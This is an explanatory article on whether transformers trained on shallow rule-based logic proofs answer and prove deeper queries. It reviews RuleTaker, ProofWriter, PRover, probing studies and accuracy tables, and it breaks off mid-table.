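# Do transformers trained on shallow rule-based proofs solve deeper ones, and what happens inside them?

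## Rules, proofs and transformer layers

A transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, can learn to answer simple logic questions. Given some facts, some if-then rules and a statement, the model decides whether the statement follows from the facts and rules. A proof may need only one rule, or it may need a chain of rules in which the conclusion of one meets a condition of the next. If a model has learned to answer questions whose proofs take up to three steps, does it also solve those that take five?

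A person who understands how to apply a rule takes the fifth step of a proof in the same way as the third. It is far from obvious that a transformer does too, because it has a fixed number of layers, usually each with its own weights, and training rewards right answers regardless of the method that produced them. Clark, Tafjord and Richardson (2020), in *Transformers as Soft Reasoners over Language*, tested this with models they called RuleTakers, and much later work keeps their general set-up. A program generates facts and rules at random, computes everything that follows from them, and turns the result into plain English. The program also records the proofs, so researchers know how many steps each question needs.

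### A small theory, worked by hand

The facts and rules in the input make up the *theory*. The *query* is the statement whose truth the model must decide. The theory changes from question to question, so remembering facts from earlier questions doesn't help the model. Here is a small theory in the RuleTaker style.

Facts: Nora is cold. Nora is young. Nora is quiet. Omar is cold.

- Rule 1: Cold people are rough.
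- Rule 2: Young people are kind.
- Rule 3: If someone is rough and kind then they are smart.
- Rule 4: If someone is smart and quiet then they are big.

Query: Nora is big.

There is no reason why smart, quiet people should be big, which is useful because ordinary knowledge about people doesn't help. The simplest way to answer the query is *forward-chaining*, which means applying every rule whose conditions hold, adding the conclusions to the known facts, and repeating until a round adds nothing.

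| Round | Rules that add something | New facts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rules 1 and 2 | Nora is rough. Omar is rough. Nora is kind. |
| 2 | Rule 3 | Nora is smart. |
| 3 | Rule 4 | Nora is big. |
| 4 | None | None |

Rule 3 contributes nothing in round 1, because at that point nobody is yet known to be rough or kind. Read backwards from the query, the same steps form a proof tree:

- Nora is big (rule 4)
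  - Nora is smart (rule 3)
    - Nora is rough (rule 1)
      - Nora is cold (fact)
    - Nora is kind (rule 2)
      - Nora is young (fact)
  - Nora is quiet (fact)

The *proof depth* of a query, written δ, is the number of successive rule applications in its shallowest proof. Here δ = 3, which is also the round in which forward-chaining first reaches the query. A query that repeats a stated fact has depth 0. The definition uses the shallowest proof because a query can have many. Adding a fifth rule, "Quiet people are big", would reduce this query's depth to 1, though the longer proof would still work. Some queries in the *ProofWriter* datasets (Tafjord, Dalvi Mishra and Clark, 2020), which build on the RuleTaker design, have more than 3,000 possible proofs.

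A proof's length is the number of sentences it uses, which the model has to find, and its depth is the number of steps that have to happen one after another. The proof above has depth 3 and uses seven sentences (four rules and three facts), because two of the rules apply in parallel in round 1. A chain of three one-condition rules has the same depth but uses only four sentences. In two examples that Clark and colleagues print in full, the depth-2 proof needs four sentences of its theory and the depth-3 proof needs five. Typically, one to six of a theory's fifteen to twenty sentences matter to a given proof. Because a transformer handles all the sentences of its input at once, depth limits it more than length does.

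The *training depth limit* is the greatest proof depth among the questions a model was trained on, and any depth above it is an *unseen depth*. The theories themselves can have consequences deeper than this limit. In the closed-world version of the ProofWriter dataset with questions up to depth 3, some theories have consequences as deep as 7. The training data includes those theories, but no questions about their consequences beyond depth 3.

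### When no proof exists

The query "Omar is big" has no proof, because the derivation stops after showing that Omar is cold and therefore rough. Under the *closed-world assumption*, whatever does not follow from the theory is false, so the answer is False. Under the *open-world assumption*, the answer is Unknown, because the query would be False only if the theory proved its opposite. Clark and colleagues used the closed-world assumption, and Tafjord and colleagues made a version of their data for each assumption.

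In a closed world, a rule condition with "not" holds whenever the positive statement has no proof, a convention called negation as failure. This can clash with common sense. In an example from Clark and colleagues, the single rule "If my car does not have gas then it is not working" implies that the car is not working, because nothing proves that it has gas. Some later studies avoid this complication by leaving negation out. *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2022) uses only rules of the form "if A and B then C", with one to three conditions, and labels each question only by whether the query has a proof.

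The depth of a provable query is set by its shortest derivation, which is the same whether one works forwards from the facts or backwards from the query. An unprovable query has no derivation, so one can only measure how deep a search goes before it fails, and that depends on the search method.

Working backwards, "Omar is big" follows from rule 4 if Omar is smart and quiet. No fact or rule makes him quiet, so that branch fails one rule below the query. The other branch goes through rule 3 to "Omar is kind" and through rule 2 to "Omar is young", where it fails three rules below the query. The RuleTaker convention, which Zhang and colleagues share, uses the depth of the shallowest failing branch, so the query has depth 1. If several rules could lead to a query, each possible proof has its own shallowest failure, and the convention takes the deepest of these. Vompa and Tammet (2026), in *The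 Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers*, instead count the rounds until forward-chaining produces no new facts, which gives "Omar is big" depth 3. Tafjord and colleagues assign no depth to unprovable queries and report them in a separate row.

This choice affects what an accuracy figure means. A score "at depth 5" may average over provable and unprovable queries, and two papers may use different criteria to assign unprovable queries to that depth. The choice can also leak the answer. Vompa and Tammet observe that when researchers balance randomly generated problems by a backward measure, most of the unprovable ones are shallow by the forward measure, so a model can use the number of rounds as a hint.

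### What a transformer does in one pass

A transformer first cuts its input into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each by a vector. It then passes all the vectors through a stack of layers. The vector that stands for one token after a given layer is that token's *hidden state*. A standard layer makes two additions to it. With a rescaling step left out, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, also leave it out, the layer computes

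h′ = h + Attention(h), and then h″ = h′ + MLP(h′),

where h stands for the hidden states that enter the layer and h″ for those that leave it. *Attention* moves information between tokens. For each token it computes a set of weights over the tokens in view, which sum to one, and adds in a mixture of their contents in those proportions. Several such operations, called attention heads, run in parallel within a layer. The MLP, a small feed-forward network, then transforms each token's vector separately. Because a layer adds to the hidden state instead of replacing it, something recorded in layer 2 can still be there in layer 6.

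A layer of this kind could carry out a round of forward-chaining. At the word "smart" in rule 3, attention could check whether "rough" and "kind" already count as proved elsewhere in the input, and the MLP could then mark "smart" as proved for later layers to use. Zhang and colleagues wrote out weights by hand for a network that works this way, one round per layer. Their construction doesn't show whether training produces anything similar.

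A single pass always goes through the same number of layers, so Vompa and Tammet's standard model uses eight layers for both a depth-1 query and a depth-6 query. Most of the evidence concerns the *direct answer*, a true-or-false verdict that the model gives without first writing out any steps. The RuleTaker models produce it by reducing the last hidden state of the first input token to a single number, where a positive number means True. There are two common ways to get around the fixed number of layers. With *written reasoning*, also called chain of thought, the model writes intermediate steps, and each new token comes from a further pass that can read the earlier tokens. A *looped transformer* applies the same block of layers repeatedly, so it can run for more steps than it did in training.

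The attention mask, which determines which tokens each token can attend to, also matters for proofs. Under a *bidirectional* mask, every token can attend to the whole input. Under a *causal* mask, which is usual in models that generate text, a token can attend only to itself and to earlier tokens, so the order of the sentences matters. If rule 4 comes before rule 3 in the text, the tokens of rule 4 can never use the fact that Nora is smart, however many layers there are, because that fact follows from rule 3. Only tokens after both rules, such as those of the query, can combine them. Vompa and Tammet compare a causal mask with a mixed one, in which the tokens of the problem all attend to each other and only the answer is causally masked.

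### Reading a hidden state

A hidden state is a list of numbers, 256 of them in that eight-layer model, and inspecting them doesn't reveal whether they record that Nora is smart. Researchers usually test for this with a *probe*. They collect hidden states from many problems, label each one with the property of interest (such as provable or not), and train a simple classifier to predict the label. *What do your logits know?* (2026) notes that the classifier is typically linear and that some probes use attention weights instead of hidden states. If the probe does well on examples held back from its training, the information is present in a form that is easy to extract. Training a separate probe after each layer shows roughly after which layer each fact becomes readable. For problems of a given depth, the layer after which accuracy stops rising is the *saturation layer*.

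A model doesn't necessarily use the information a probe can read from its hidden states. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, show this outside logic, in a twelve-layer vision transformer trained to count black shapes on a grid. They trained probes to read the count from single tokens. They also tested whether the model used those tokens' hidden states, through *activation patching*. They ran the network on a picture with two shapes and on one with a single shape, copied a hidden state from the first run into the same layer of the second, and checked whether the answer changed. In the last layers, probes read the total from tokens lying on a shape with over 90% accuracy, but copying those hidden states did not change the answer. In the middle layers, the probes did much worse on such tokens, yet copying their hidden states changed the answer from one to two.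 The evidence comes from one small model and twenty pairs of pictures, and Huang and Chang call their explanation of the pattern preliminary, but one clear case is enough to show that we can't infer that a model uses information just because a probe can read it.

Language models show the same gap. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) reports that when a model gave the wrong answer, a probe on the final layer still identified the right one with an accuracy of 0.739, or 37 times chance. But probes can also detect features that drive behaviour. In *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026), deleting the features that the probe and model shared changed the model's output much more often than deleting the same number of features that only the probe relied on. So if a probe finds "Nora is smart" at layer 5, the network may be using that fact to derive "Nora is big", or it may derive the fact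 as a by-product and reach the answer by another route. Distinguishing the two requires altering the hidden state and checking whether the answer changes.

### What a good score at depth five could mean

If a model trained on proofs of up to three steps gets nearly all depth-5 queries right, it has ideally learned a reusable inference step: find the rules whose conditions hold, mark their conclusions, and repeat. An ordinary transformer has no obvious way to learn this from shallow proofs. Even if layers 2 to 4 learn to carry out the three rounds needed in training, layers 5 and 6 have separate weights and need not learn the same operation. A network that repeats one block of layers uses the same weights each time. *Loop, Think, & Generalize* (2026) compares the two designs on chains of knowledge stored in the weights rather than given in the input. Ordinary transformers struggled beyond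 their training depth, while repeated layers reached deeper chains when run for more iterations, although too many iterations made the predictions worse.

The model may instead use a parallel method that needs fewer layers than the proof has steps. It can combine rules before applying them to any facts, which is called *rule composition*. In the theory above, rules 3 and 4 merge into "rough, kind and quiet people are big". If one layer does this while also deriving that Nora is rough and kind, the next layer can apply the merged rule, so a depth-3 query takes two layers. On a chain of one-condition rules, each round of merging can double the distance covered, so three rounds span eight steps. A model that works like this could easily pass a test at depth 5 and still fail at depth 12. It could fail at shallower depths when rules have several conditions, because merged rules can have more conditions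 than the rules they combine.

The score may instead come from a *shortcut*, a property of the problem that correlates with the answer and lets the model guess without proving anything. For example, more rules mean more ways to prove a query. In one of Zhang and colleagues' randomly generated datasets, queries in theories with more than 40 rules were true well over half the time. A model that relies on such regularities can do well at an unseen depth as long as the deeper test questions come from the same generator as the training questions. Its accuracy should fall on problems of the same depth from a different generator.

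## True-or-false answers at unseen proof depths

Clark and colleagues trained the same network five times, each with a different limit on question depth, and tested every version on questions needing proofs of up to five steps. The version trained to depth 3 got 97.6% of the depth-5 questions right, almost as many as at the depths it was trained on. The versions trained to depths 0 and 1 got about 12% right, compared with 50% for guessing. The explanation for both results starts with how the program generates its questions.

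### Generating the questions

The RuleTaker program draws up to 16 facts and up to nine rules at random. Half of the questions concern people and their attributes, as in the Nora example. The other half concern animals and add relations, such as "The rabbit eats the squirrel". The program can't control depth directly, so if no consequence of a theory is deep enough for the dataset, it throws the theory away and starts again.

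For each depth up to the limit, the program then generates one true question and one false one, making the false one by negating a consequence of the same depth. At depth 3, the Nora theory could yield "Nora is big" (True) and "Nora is not big" (False). The program also adds an equal number of questions about facts that do not follow from the theory, and negates half of them so that True and False answers are equally common. For example, "Omar is big" is False, but "Omar is not big" is True.

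Clark and colleagues made five datasets of 100,000 questions each, with training depth limits of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 5. They used 70% of each for training and 20% for testing, with no theory appearing in both parts. The network was RoBERTa-large, a 24-layer bidirectional transformer pretrained on large amounts of ordinary text. They first trained it further on reading-comprehension questions from school exams, then trained it on the rules to give a single true-or-false output for each theory and query.

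### Accuracy at each depth

The table gives the percentage of right answers on the test set with questions up to depth 5. Bold figures are for unseen depths.

| Query depth | Questions | Trained to 0 | Trained to 1 | Trained to 2 | Trained to 3 | Trained to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6,299 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 4,434 | **57.9** | 99.0 | 98.8 | 98.5 | 98.4 |
| 2 | 2,915 | **34.3** | **36.8** | 98.8 | 98.8 | 98.4 |
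| 3 | 2,396 | **20.4** | **23.1** | **71.1** | 98.5 | 98.8 |
| 4 | 2,134 | **10.2** | **11.4** | **43.4** | **98.8** | 99.2 |
| 5 | 2,003 | **11.2** | **12.3** | **37.2** | **97.6** | 99.8 |

The scores below 50% come from a rule that treats a fact as true if the theory states it and as false otherwise. A model trained only on depth-0 questions can get all of them right with this rule. On a depth-5 question, the rule wrongly labels the derived fact false and its negation true. It still gives the right answer when the fact has no proof, but there are few such questions at depth 5. The program generates about the same number of provable questions for each depth, so the large surplus at depths 0 and 1 must consist mostly of unprovable ones. That fits the RuleTaker convention of measuring unprovable queries by their shallowest failing branch.

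The model trained to depth 1 has learned to apply a rule once. On deeper questions, it scores only slightly higher than the model trained on questions that require no rule, with 36.8% against 34.3% at depth 2 and 12.3% against 11.2% at depth 5. It seems to treat any statement that needs a second step as unprovable.

Increasing the training depth from 2 to 3 raises accuracy at depth 5 from 37.2% to 97.6%. Clark and colleagues report that models generalize better as the training depth grows, but they don't test why. A model trained to depth 2 gets every training question right whether it stops after two steps or continues, because no training question has an answer that depends on a third. Which method it learns therefore depends on which is easier for the network. One plausible explanation is that a separate check for each depth is easy to learn when there are only one or two depths to cover,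 but with three a more general method becomes easier.

The datasets also differ in how many consequences their theories have, because the program discards theories that don't reach the depth limit, and those that reach a higher limit have more consequences. In the closed-world data that Tafjord and colleagues regenerated to the same design, a theory has 3.3 consequences on average in the depth-2 dataset and 5.1 in the depth-3 dataset. The model trained to depth 3 was therefore given theories with more consequences as well as deeper questions, and the experiment can't separate the effects of the two.

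### The jump with other networks

If a third step were special, the jump should come at the same place in other networks. Clark and colleagues repeated the training with BERT, a transformer of similar design, and two older kinds of network. One, ESIM, is a recurrent network that reads a text word by word and had no earlier training on large amounts of text. The other, the decomposable attention model, is a simple network they included to check that the questions weren't trivial.

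Saha, Ghosh and colleagues (2020), in *PROVER*, kept RoBERTa-large and the true-or-false output but trained the network to predict the proof at the same time. Two extra outputs identify the facts and rules in the proof and the links between them. Their model, PRover, skips the training on exam questions. The figures below are percentages for the whole test set, including both seen and unseen depths.

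| Training depth limit | RoBERTa (RuleTaker) | BERT | PRover | ESIM | Decomposable attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 53.5 | 53.5 | 68.7 | 53.5 | 56.5 |
| 1 | 63.5 | 64.1 | 73.7 | 66.4 | 58.1 |
| 2 | 83.9 | 90.6 | 89.6 | 73.2 | 56.4 |
| 3 | 98.9 | 95.3 | 98.6 | 79.6 | 57.4 |

RoBERTa, BERT and ESIM score exactly the same after training on depth 0, which suggests that all three learned the same lookup rule. After training to depth 2, BERT is well ahead of RoBERTa. Depths 0 to 2 make up about 13,650 of the 20,192 test questions. Even if BERT answered all of those correctly, its total score means it also got at least about 71% of the deeper ones right, compared with 52% for RoBERTa. BERT thus gets much of the benefit of deeper training one step earlier than RoBERTa, but scores lower than RoBERTa after training to depth 3. The sharp jump between training to depth 2 and training to depth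 3 is therefore specific to RoBERTa and the way it was trained.

These overall scores need careful reading because shallow questions dominate them. PRover's 15-point lead after training on depth 0 comes mostly from no longer being systematically wrong on deeper questions. If it answers the depth-0 questions correctly, as RuleTaker does, its accuracy on the rest is about 55%, roughly the level of guessing, against 32% for RuleTaker. Its gain after training to depth 2 is better evidence of generalization. By the same calculation, it answers at least 68% of the questions at depths 3 to 5 correctly, against 52% for RuleTaker. Saha and colleagues attribute the gain to the extra information in the proofs. After training to depth 3, PRover has no advantage over RuleTaker, and its accuracy at depths 4 and 5 must be at least 93%.

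A different training method also moves the jump to a lower limit. *Neural Unification for Logic Reasoning over Natural Language* (2021) trained BERT-based models to turn the vector for a deep query into one equivalent to a depth-0 query, which the model can answer by lookup. When trained to depth 1 or 2, these models beat RuleTaker models at the unseen depths, most clearly at depth 5 after training to depth 2. So shallow questions can be enough if the training encourages the network to reduce a query step by step, which training on labels alone does less.

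Earlier exposure to English also matters. Clark and colleagues replaced each word in the depth-3 dataset with the same random word every time it appeared, which destroyed the grammar but kept the logical structure. RoBERTa's score fell from 99.3% to 83.3%, even though it was trained on the scrambled text and tested on questions of familiar depth. A program that used only the form of the rules would have scored the same on both versions.

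### A larger model with a lower score

The ProofWriter experiments used T5, a text-generating transformer, in versions with 770 million and 11 billion parameters. In the single-pass set-up, Tafjord and colleagues trained it to output an answer followed by a proof. Because the answer comes first, the model can't use its written proof to choose the answer, although learning to write proofs may still have shaped the network. The next table gives answer accuracy after training to depth 3, for provable queries only.

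| Query depth | Closed world, 770M | Closed world, 11B | Open world, 770M | Open world, 11B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100 | 99.2 | 99.7 | 99.8 |
| 4 | 98.9 | 95.4 | 99.5 | 99.3 |
| 5 | 92.3 | 72.9 | 98.9 | 93.7 |

The larger model is worse at depth 5 under both assumptions, and by almost 20 points in the closed world. It has enough capacity for the task, since it got 99.9% of the closed-world questions at depth 5 right when Tafjord and colleagues trained it to that depth. More parameters evidently give a network more ways to fit the shallow questions, and some of these don't extend to deeper ones. But the larger model was better at writing out correct proofs at unseen depths, so even within one experiment, which model generalizes better depends on what is measured.

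The gap between the closed-world and open-world results is harder to interpret. In a closed world, a proof that uses "not" may depend on ruling out every proof of the positive statement, whereas in an open world the model must derive the negated statement itself. That could make closed-world questions harder at the same nominal depth. But Tafjord and colleagues also generated the theories with negation separately for the two versions, and they did not isolate the effect of treating negation differently.

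The experiments behind the 72.9% and RuleTaker's 97.6% differ in architecture and output, and the new closed-world theories leave out negated facts and some irregular rules that the old ones contained. The lower figure therefore doesn't establish that the original result failed to replicate. The safer conclusion is that training to depth 3 on data of this kind doesn't guarantee good answers at depth 5. The outcome varies with model size and the treatment of negation, neither of which changes the number of steps in a proof.

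### Removing sentences from the theory

A model can answer correctly at depth 5 without finding the proof, so Clark and colleagues checked which sentences its answers depend on. If a model answers True because it has found a proof, removing a sentence that every proof needs should change the answer to False, while removing any other sentence should make no difference.

The test used theories without negation, because with negation, deleting one sentence can make another fact true. It included nearly 114,000 altered versions of 5,904 provable questions, each with a single sentence deleted. When the deleted sentence was irrelevant, the model kept its answer in over 99% of cases. When the sentence was necessary, the model changed its answer from True to False in 81% of the cases it had originally answered correctly.

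This is fairly strong evidence against the crudest shortcuts. A model that relied on the number of rules in the theory would barely react to one missing sentence, and would react the same way whether or not the missing rule was needed. But in the remaining 19% of cases, the model still answered True when no proof remained, which a formal theorem prover would never do. Saha and colleagues add that the test shows at most which sentences matter, not how the model chains them together. The 81% is also an average over all depths, so performance on long proofs could be much worse.

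Gaskell, Miao and colleagues (2022), in *Logically Consistent Adversarial Attacks for Soft Theorem Provers*, found signs of this. They trained a second network to alter problems so that a RoBERTa-large model with 99.3% accuracy on the RuleTaker test would answer them incorrectly. This network could negate the query, delete sentences, or replace a stated fact with a rule that derives it from other facts. After each change, a symbolic solver recomputed the correct answer.

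The attacks succeeded on 28.6% of the questions. The success rate rose with the length of the proof, from 19.3% for one sentence to 30.0% for two and 47.4% for three or more. The attacker learned to look for weak spots, so these are not error rates on ordinary questions. Random changes succeeded in 10.4% of attempts.

The attacker often deleted a fact at the far end of a deep proof, and the model still answered True. Gaskell and colleagues suggest that the model searches backwards from the query but stops before it reaches the facts. Such a model would get most ordinary test questions right if a partly completed proof usually means a full one exists. They inferred this from reading successful attacks and did not look inside the network for the search. They also think shortcuts play only a minor role, since a model that relied on them heavily would have been easier to fool.

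### Hand-written and paraphrased theories

Clark and colleagues also tested the same models on theories that the RuleTaker program had not generated. On a well-known logic puzzle about which birds can fly, the model trained to depth 3 answered all 40 questions correctly in each of two wordings, with no further training. Four sets of rules about electrical circuits were harder. On the largest, with 12 rules, accuracy fell from 97.5% after training to depth 1 to 86.0% after depth 3 and 76.7% after depth 5. The researchers traced most of the errors to a type of unprovable query that the program rarely generates. Training on deeper proofs did not fill this gap, and may have made the models too likely to answer True.

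Paraphrasing had a much larger effect. Clark and colleagues asked crowdworkers to rewrite facts and rules in their own words, and built 40,000 questions from the results. "Alan is blue. Alan is rough. Alan is young." might become "Alan is on the young side, but rough. He often feels rather blue." The table shows accuracy on these questions by proof depth.

| Query depth | Trained to 3 | Trained to 5 | Trained to 3, plus paraphrases |
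|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84.5 | 85.8 | 99.8 |
| 1 | 75.7 | 73.6 | 99.3 |
| 2 | 49.3 | 48.6 | 98.2 |
| 3 | 21.7 | 26.6 | 96.7 |
| 4 | 18.3 | 25.4 | 90.1 |

The model trained to depth 3 scores 18.3% at depth 4 on the reworded sentences, down from 98.8% on the program's own sentences. Unfamiliar depth can't be the main reason, because the model trained to depth 5 scores only 25.4%. The results are consistent with the models often misreading individual reworded sentences. A deep proof depends on several sentences, so misreading one would break the chain, and the model would then treat the query as unprovable. That would also explain why the scores fall below 50%, as they did after training on depth 0.

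Training on paraphrases largely reverses this drop, so the network can handle looser wording and several steps of inference together. The paraphrased test set has only 142 depth-4 questions, so the exact figures for that depth are less certain than the others, but the drop across depths 0 to 3 doesn't depend on them. Whatever the original model learned from three-step proofs was closely tied to the sentence patterns in which it had seen them.

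Later work confirms that models can answer the paraphrased questions once they have trained on them. Pirozelli, José and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing Logical Reasoning Capabilities of Encoder-Only Transformer Models*, trained 21 transformers on these questions, and 19 scored above 95%. They then froze the layers of the RoBERTa-large model and trained only a new output on other logic datasets. On LogicNLI, which has four possible answers, this model reached 36.0%, while a RoBERTa-large model trained on LogicNLI itself reached 68.0% under the same conditions. Some of that gap is expected because LogicNLI uses a wider range of logic and has an answer category for paradoxes, which RuleTaker lacks. Still, the model learned little from RuleTaker questions that a simple new output could use on other datasets, despite its near-perfect scores.

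### Uncertain rules

Two variants of the task attach probabilities to the rules, and their results show that a score at an unseen depth can easily mislead. *RuleBert* (2021) reports that models trained to depths 3 and 4 do fairly well at depth 5, but also that the model trained only on depth 0 scores higher on deeper questions. That model treats anything that needs a chain of rules as false, just as the RuleTaker model did. Here, chaining uncertain rules often makes the correct answer false too, so the same mistake raises the score instead of lowering it.

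The better models may not be using the rules in the input either. The dataset draws on about 100 rules whose probabilities never change, so a network can learn them during training. When Nafar, Venable and Kordjamshidi (2023), in *Teaching Probabilistic Logical Reasoning to Transformers*, deleted all the rules from the input, the score of a RoBERTa model trained to depth 3 rose from 69.6% to 78.7% at depth 5. Results on this test of unseen depth are therefore weak evidence that a model can apply rules given in the input.

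To force models to read the rules, Nafar and colleagues added words such as "usually" and "seldom" to RuleTaker's rules, each with a fixed probability, so the same rule can be likely in one theory and unlikely in another. They asked the model for the probability of the query and counted an answer as right if it was within 0.01 of the true value. After training to depth 3, RoBERTa got 14.9% right at depth 3 and 14.7% at depth 5. Accuracy barely fell at the unseen depth, but only because it was already low at the depths seen in training, including 29.6% at depth 1.

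They also tried a training penalty for inconsistent intermediate steps. The penalty grows with the difference between the probability the model gives a derived fact and the product of the probabilities of the rule and its conditions. With it, accuracy at depth 5 rose from 14.7% to 33.4%, but the model without the penalty was unusually poor at this training depth, so the size of the gain is partly luck. After training to depth 2, accuracy rose from 26.7% to 30.4%, and after training to depth 1, it fell slightly. As with PRover, information about the intermediate steps helped most models at unseen depths, but it did not replace training on proofs with a few steps.

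### How unseen the depths are

Even RuleTaker's best result covers only questions one or two steps beyond the training depth limit. Two extra steps are enough to separate some systems. In *Towards Generalizable and Faithful Logic Reasoning over Natural Language via Resolution Refutation* (2024), three systems that build a proof in steps before answering were trained to depth 3, and their answer accuracy dropped by 1.6%, 14.4% and 24.5% between depths 3 and 5. But a small drop over two steps doesn't imply a small drop over five. In the closed-world setting, the 11-billion-parameter T5 model lost about 4 points between depths 3 and 4, then more than 22 between depths 4 and 5. If the test had stopped at depth 4, the model would have seemed to generalize well. The RuleTaker figures don't rule out a similar drop at depth 6 or 7.

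Five steps are also few for a network with 24 layers. A model could use several layers for each step and still have enough, or it could use rule composition and need fewer layers than steps. Both methods would work at depth 5, so a test that ends there can't show which one the model uses. That depth is also far below the point at which a fixed number of layers would become a problem.

Depths 4 and 5 are also not entirely new because the program makes sure that a theory is deep enough for its dataset but doesn't remove deeper ones. A model trained on questions up to depth 3 has therefore already processed some inputs that contain longer chains, up to depth 7 in ProofWriter's closed-world data.

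Training on theories that have deeper consequences probably doesn't help much on its own. Theories in ProofWriter's closed-world depth-0 dataset have consequences up to depth 8, yet a model trained on RuleTaker's depth-0 questions learned only lookup. The choice of false facts may matter more subtly. The program that generates the questions uses only facts with no proof at any depth as false examples, so it never labels a depth-4 consequence false because of the depth limit. Training to depth 3 therefore never penalizes a model for reasoning further. If deeper consequences were labelled false, the same network would have to learn to stop at depth 3.

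The deeper questions also share their vocabulary, sentence patterns and range of theory sizes with the training questions. However, more follows from their theories, with an average of 9.8 consequences per theory in ProofWriter's closed-world depth-5 dataset, compared with 5.1 in its depth-3 dataset. A harder test would go well past depth 5 and take its theories from a different generator. Vompa and Tammet altered their training data to discourage shortcuts. Their direct answers were nearly as accurate as written reasoning when the network had enough layers, but models still needed written reasoning to solve problems deeper than those they had trained on.

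## Writing out proofs longer than those seen in training

Writing out a proof spreads the work over many passes through the model. This should help with deep proofs, but only if the model writes down each intermediate conclusion before it needs it. Tafjord and colleagues compared a method that does this with one that doesn't, training both on proofs up to depth 3. On closed-world proofs of depth 5, the method that writes down intermediate conclusions first got 87.8% right, and the other got 27.4%.

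### Whole proofs and single steps

One of the ProofWriter examples has a theory with these sentences, given here in shortened form:

- Facts: Erin is young (fact 1). Charlie is big (fact 5). Charlie is blue (fact 16).
- Rule 10: young and not kind → big
- Rule 11: blue → kind
- Rule 12: kind → young
- Rule 18: big and young → quiet

The query, "Charlie is quiet", has depth 3. In the single-pass method, the model reads the theory and the query, then writes the answer followed by the whole proof:

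`# rule18%conc1 & fact5 # rule12%conc2 # rule11%conc3 fact16`

Each # introduces a rule and its conclusion, followed by whatever satisfies the rule's conditions, and & joins two conditions. After this string, the model writes out what the labels stand for: conc1 is "Charlie is quiet", conc2 is "Charlie is young" and conc3 is "Charlie is kind". The model writes the proof backwards, giving rule 18, the last step of the derivation, before rules 12 and 11. It writes out what the intermediate conclusions say only after choosing every rule, so this text can't help it find the proof.

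In the iterated method, the model writes one step at a time. It reads the theory without the query and produces a single new fact, along with the rule and facts behind it. A program adds the fact to the theory and runs the model again, until the output is "None". In a closed world, a run on the sentences above could look like this:

| Call | New fact | One-step proof |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Charlie is kind. | Fact 16, rule 11 |
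| 2 | Erin is big. | Fact 1, no proof that Erin is kind, rule 10 |
| 3 | Charlie is young. | Call 1, rule 12 |
| 4 | Charlie is quiet. | Fact 5, call 3, rule 18 |
| 5 | Erin is quiet. | Fact 1, call 2, rule 18 |
| 6 | None | |

The program then looks for the query among the facts. If it finds the query, the answer is True, and if it finds the opposite, the answer is False. If it finds neither, it uses the closed-world or open-world assumption to decide the answer. It joins the one-step proofs into the full proof. This is forward chaining with a trained network applying the rules, one new fact per call.

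The training examples have the same form. A theory with three consequences yields four examples. In the first, the target is one of the consequences. In the next two, the earlier consequences have been added to the theory and the target is another one. In the last, all three have been added and the target is "None". The order of the consequences is random, except that each one comes after the facts it depends on.

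### Right answers with wrong proofs

The table shows the percentage of the 11-billion-parameter model's proofs that were correct after it was trained on proofs up to depth 3. A proof counts as correct only if its facts, rules and links exactly match those of a proof in the dataset.

| Query depth | Closed world, whole proof | Closed world, iterated | Open world, whole proof | Open world, iterated |
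|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.7 | 95.4 | 99.8 | 97.8 |
| 2 | 98.2 | 91.7 | 98.8 | 97.3 |
| 3 | 93.4 | 90.4 | 94.5 | 97.1 |
| 4 | 69.9 | 88.9 | 71.4 | 96.5 |
| 5 | 27.4 | 87.8 | 35.1 | 86.4 |

On proofs no deeper than those seen in training, the single-pass model is usually slightly more accurate than the iterated method. On deeper proofs, its accuracy drops quickly, while the iterated method's falls much less. A larger network doesn't close the gap. With the iterated method, the 770-million-parameter model gets 85.4% of closed-world depth-5 proofs right, about three times as many as the 11-billion-parameter model writing whole proofs. The single-pass model can learn to write proofs this deep, since it reaches 89.3% at depth 5 when its training includes that depth.

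The single-pass model gets answers right much more often than proofs. It answers 72.9% of closed-world depth-5 questions correctly, but for 45.5% of all these questions it gives the right answer with a wrong proof. In the open world, it does this for 58.6% of questions.

Even proofs scored as correct often contain mistakes, because the scoring ignores the wording of the intermediate conclusions. Tafjord and colleagues checked these conclusions by turning each step of a proof into a separate depth-1 question. If a step cites two facts and a rule, the model is given only those sentences and asked whether the stated conclusion follows. Only 13.8% of the model's closed-world depth-5 proofs were scored as correct and passed this check at every step. The model answers depth-1 questions almost perfectly, so a failed check usually means that the step cites the right sentences but states the wrong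 conclusion. Iterated proofs don't need the check, because they consist of steps the model actually took.

Saha and colleagues found a similar gap with PRover, which marks the sentences and links of a proof instead of writing text. An optimization program then picks the most probable set of links that forms a connected proof. After training to depth 5, PRover's answers are at least 98.8% correct at every depth, but its proof accuracy falls steadily:

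| Query depth | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct proofs (%) | 98.4 | 93.2 | 84.8 | 80.5 | 72.5 | 65.1 |

The training data includes all of these depths. When trained only on depths up to 3, PRover gets 79.1% of the proofs in the whole test set right, down from 87.1%. If its proofs at depths 0 to 3 are as accurate as those in the table, about 30% of its proofs at depths 4 and 5 are correct, although at least 93% of its answers are.

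*Probabilistic Graph Reasoning for Natural Proof Generation* (2021) introduced a successor to PRover that takes its predicted proof into account when choosing the answer. After training only to depth 1, it answers 97.7% of the whole test set correctly, compared with 63.5% for RuleTaker, so at least 95% of its answers at depths 2 to 5 must be right. But its overall proof accuracy is 63.9%, almost the same as PRover's 63.8% after the same training. A network can evidently learn to answer deep questions from very shallow ones without being able to reproduce their proofs.

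PRover may not be guessing the answer when its proof is wrong. On average, it finds six of the seven links in a depth-5 proof, and one missing link makes the whole proof wrong.

### How errors add up over five steps

If each step succeeds independently with probability p, a chain of n steps succeeds with probability pⁿ. The iterated model's closed-world accuracy at depth 1 is 95.4%, so a chain of five steps should succeed about 79% of the time (0.954⁵). The next table compares this prediction with the results.

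| Query depth | Closed world, predicted | Closed world, observed | Open world, predicted | Open world, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 91.0 | 91.7 | 95.6 | 97.3 |
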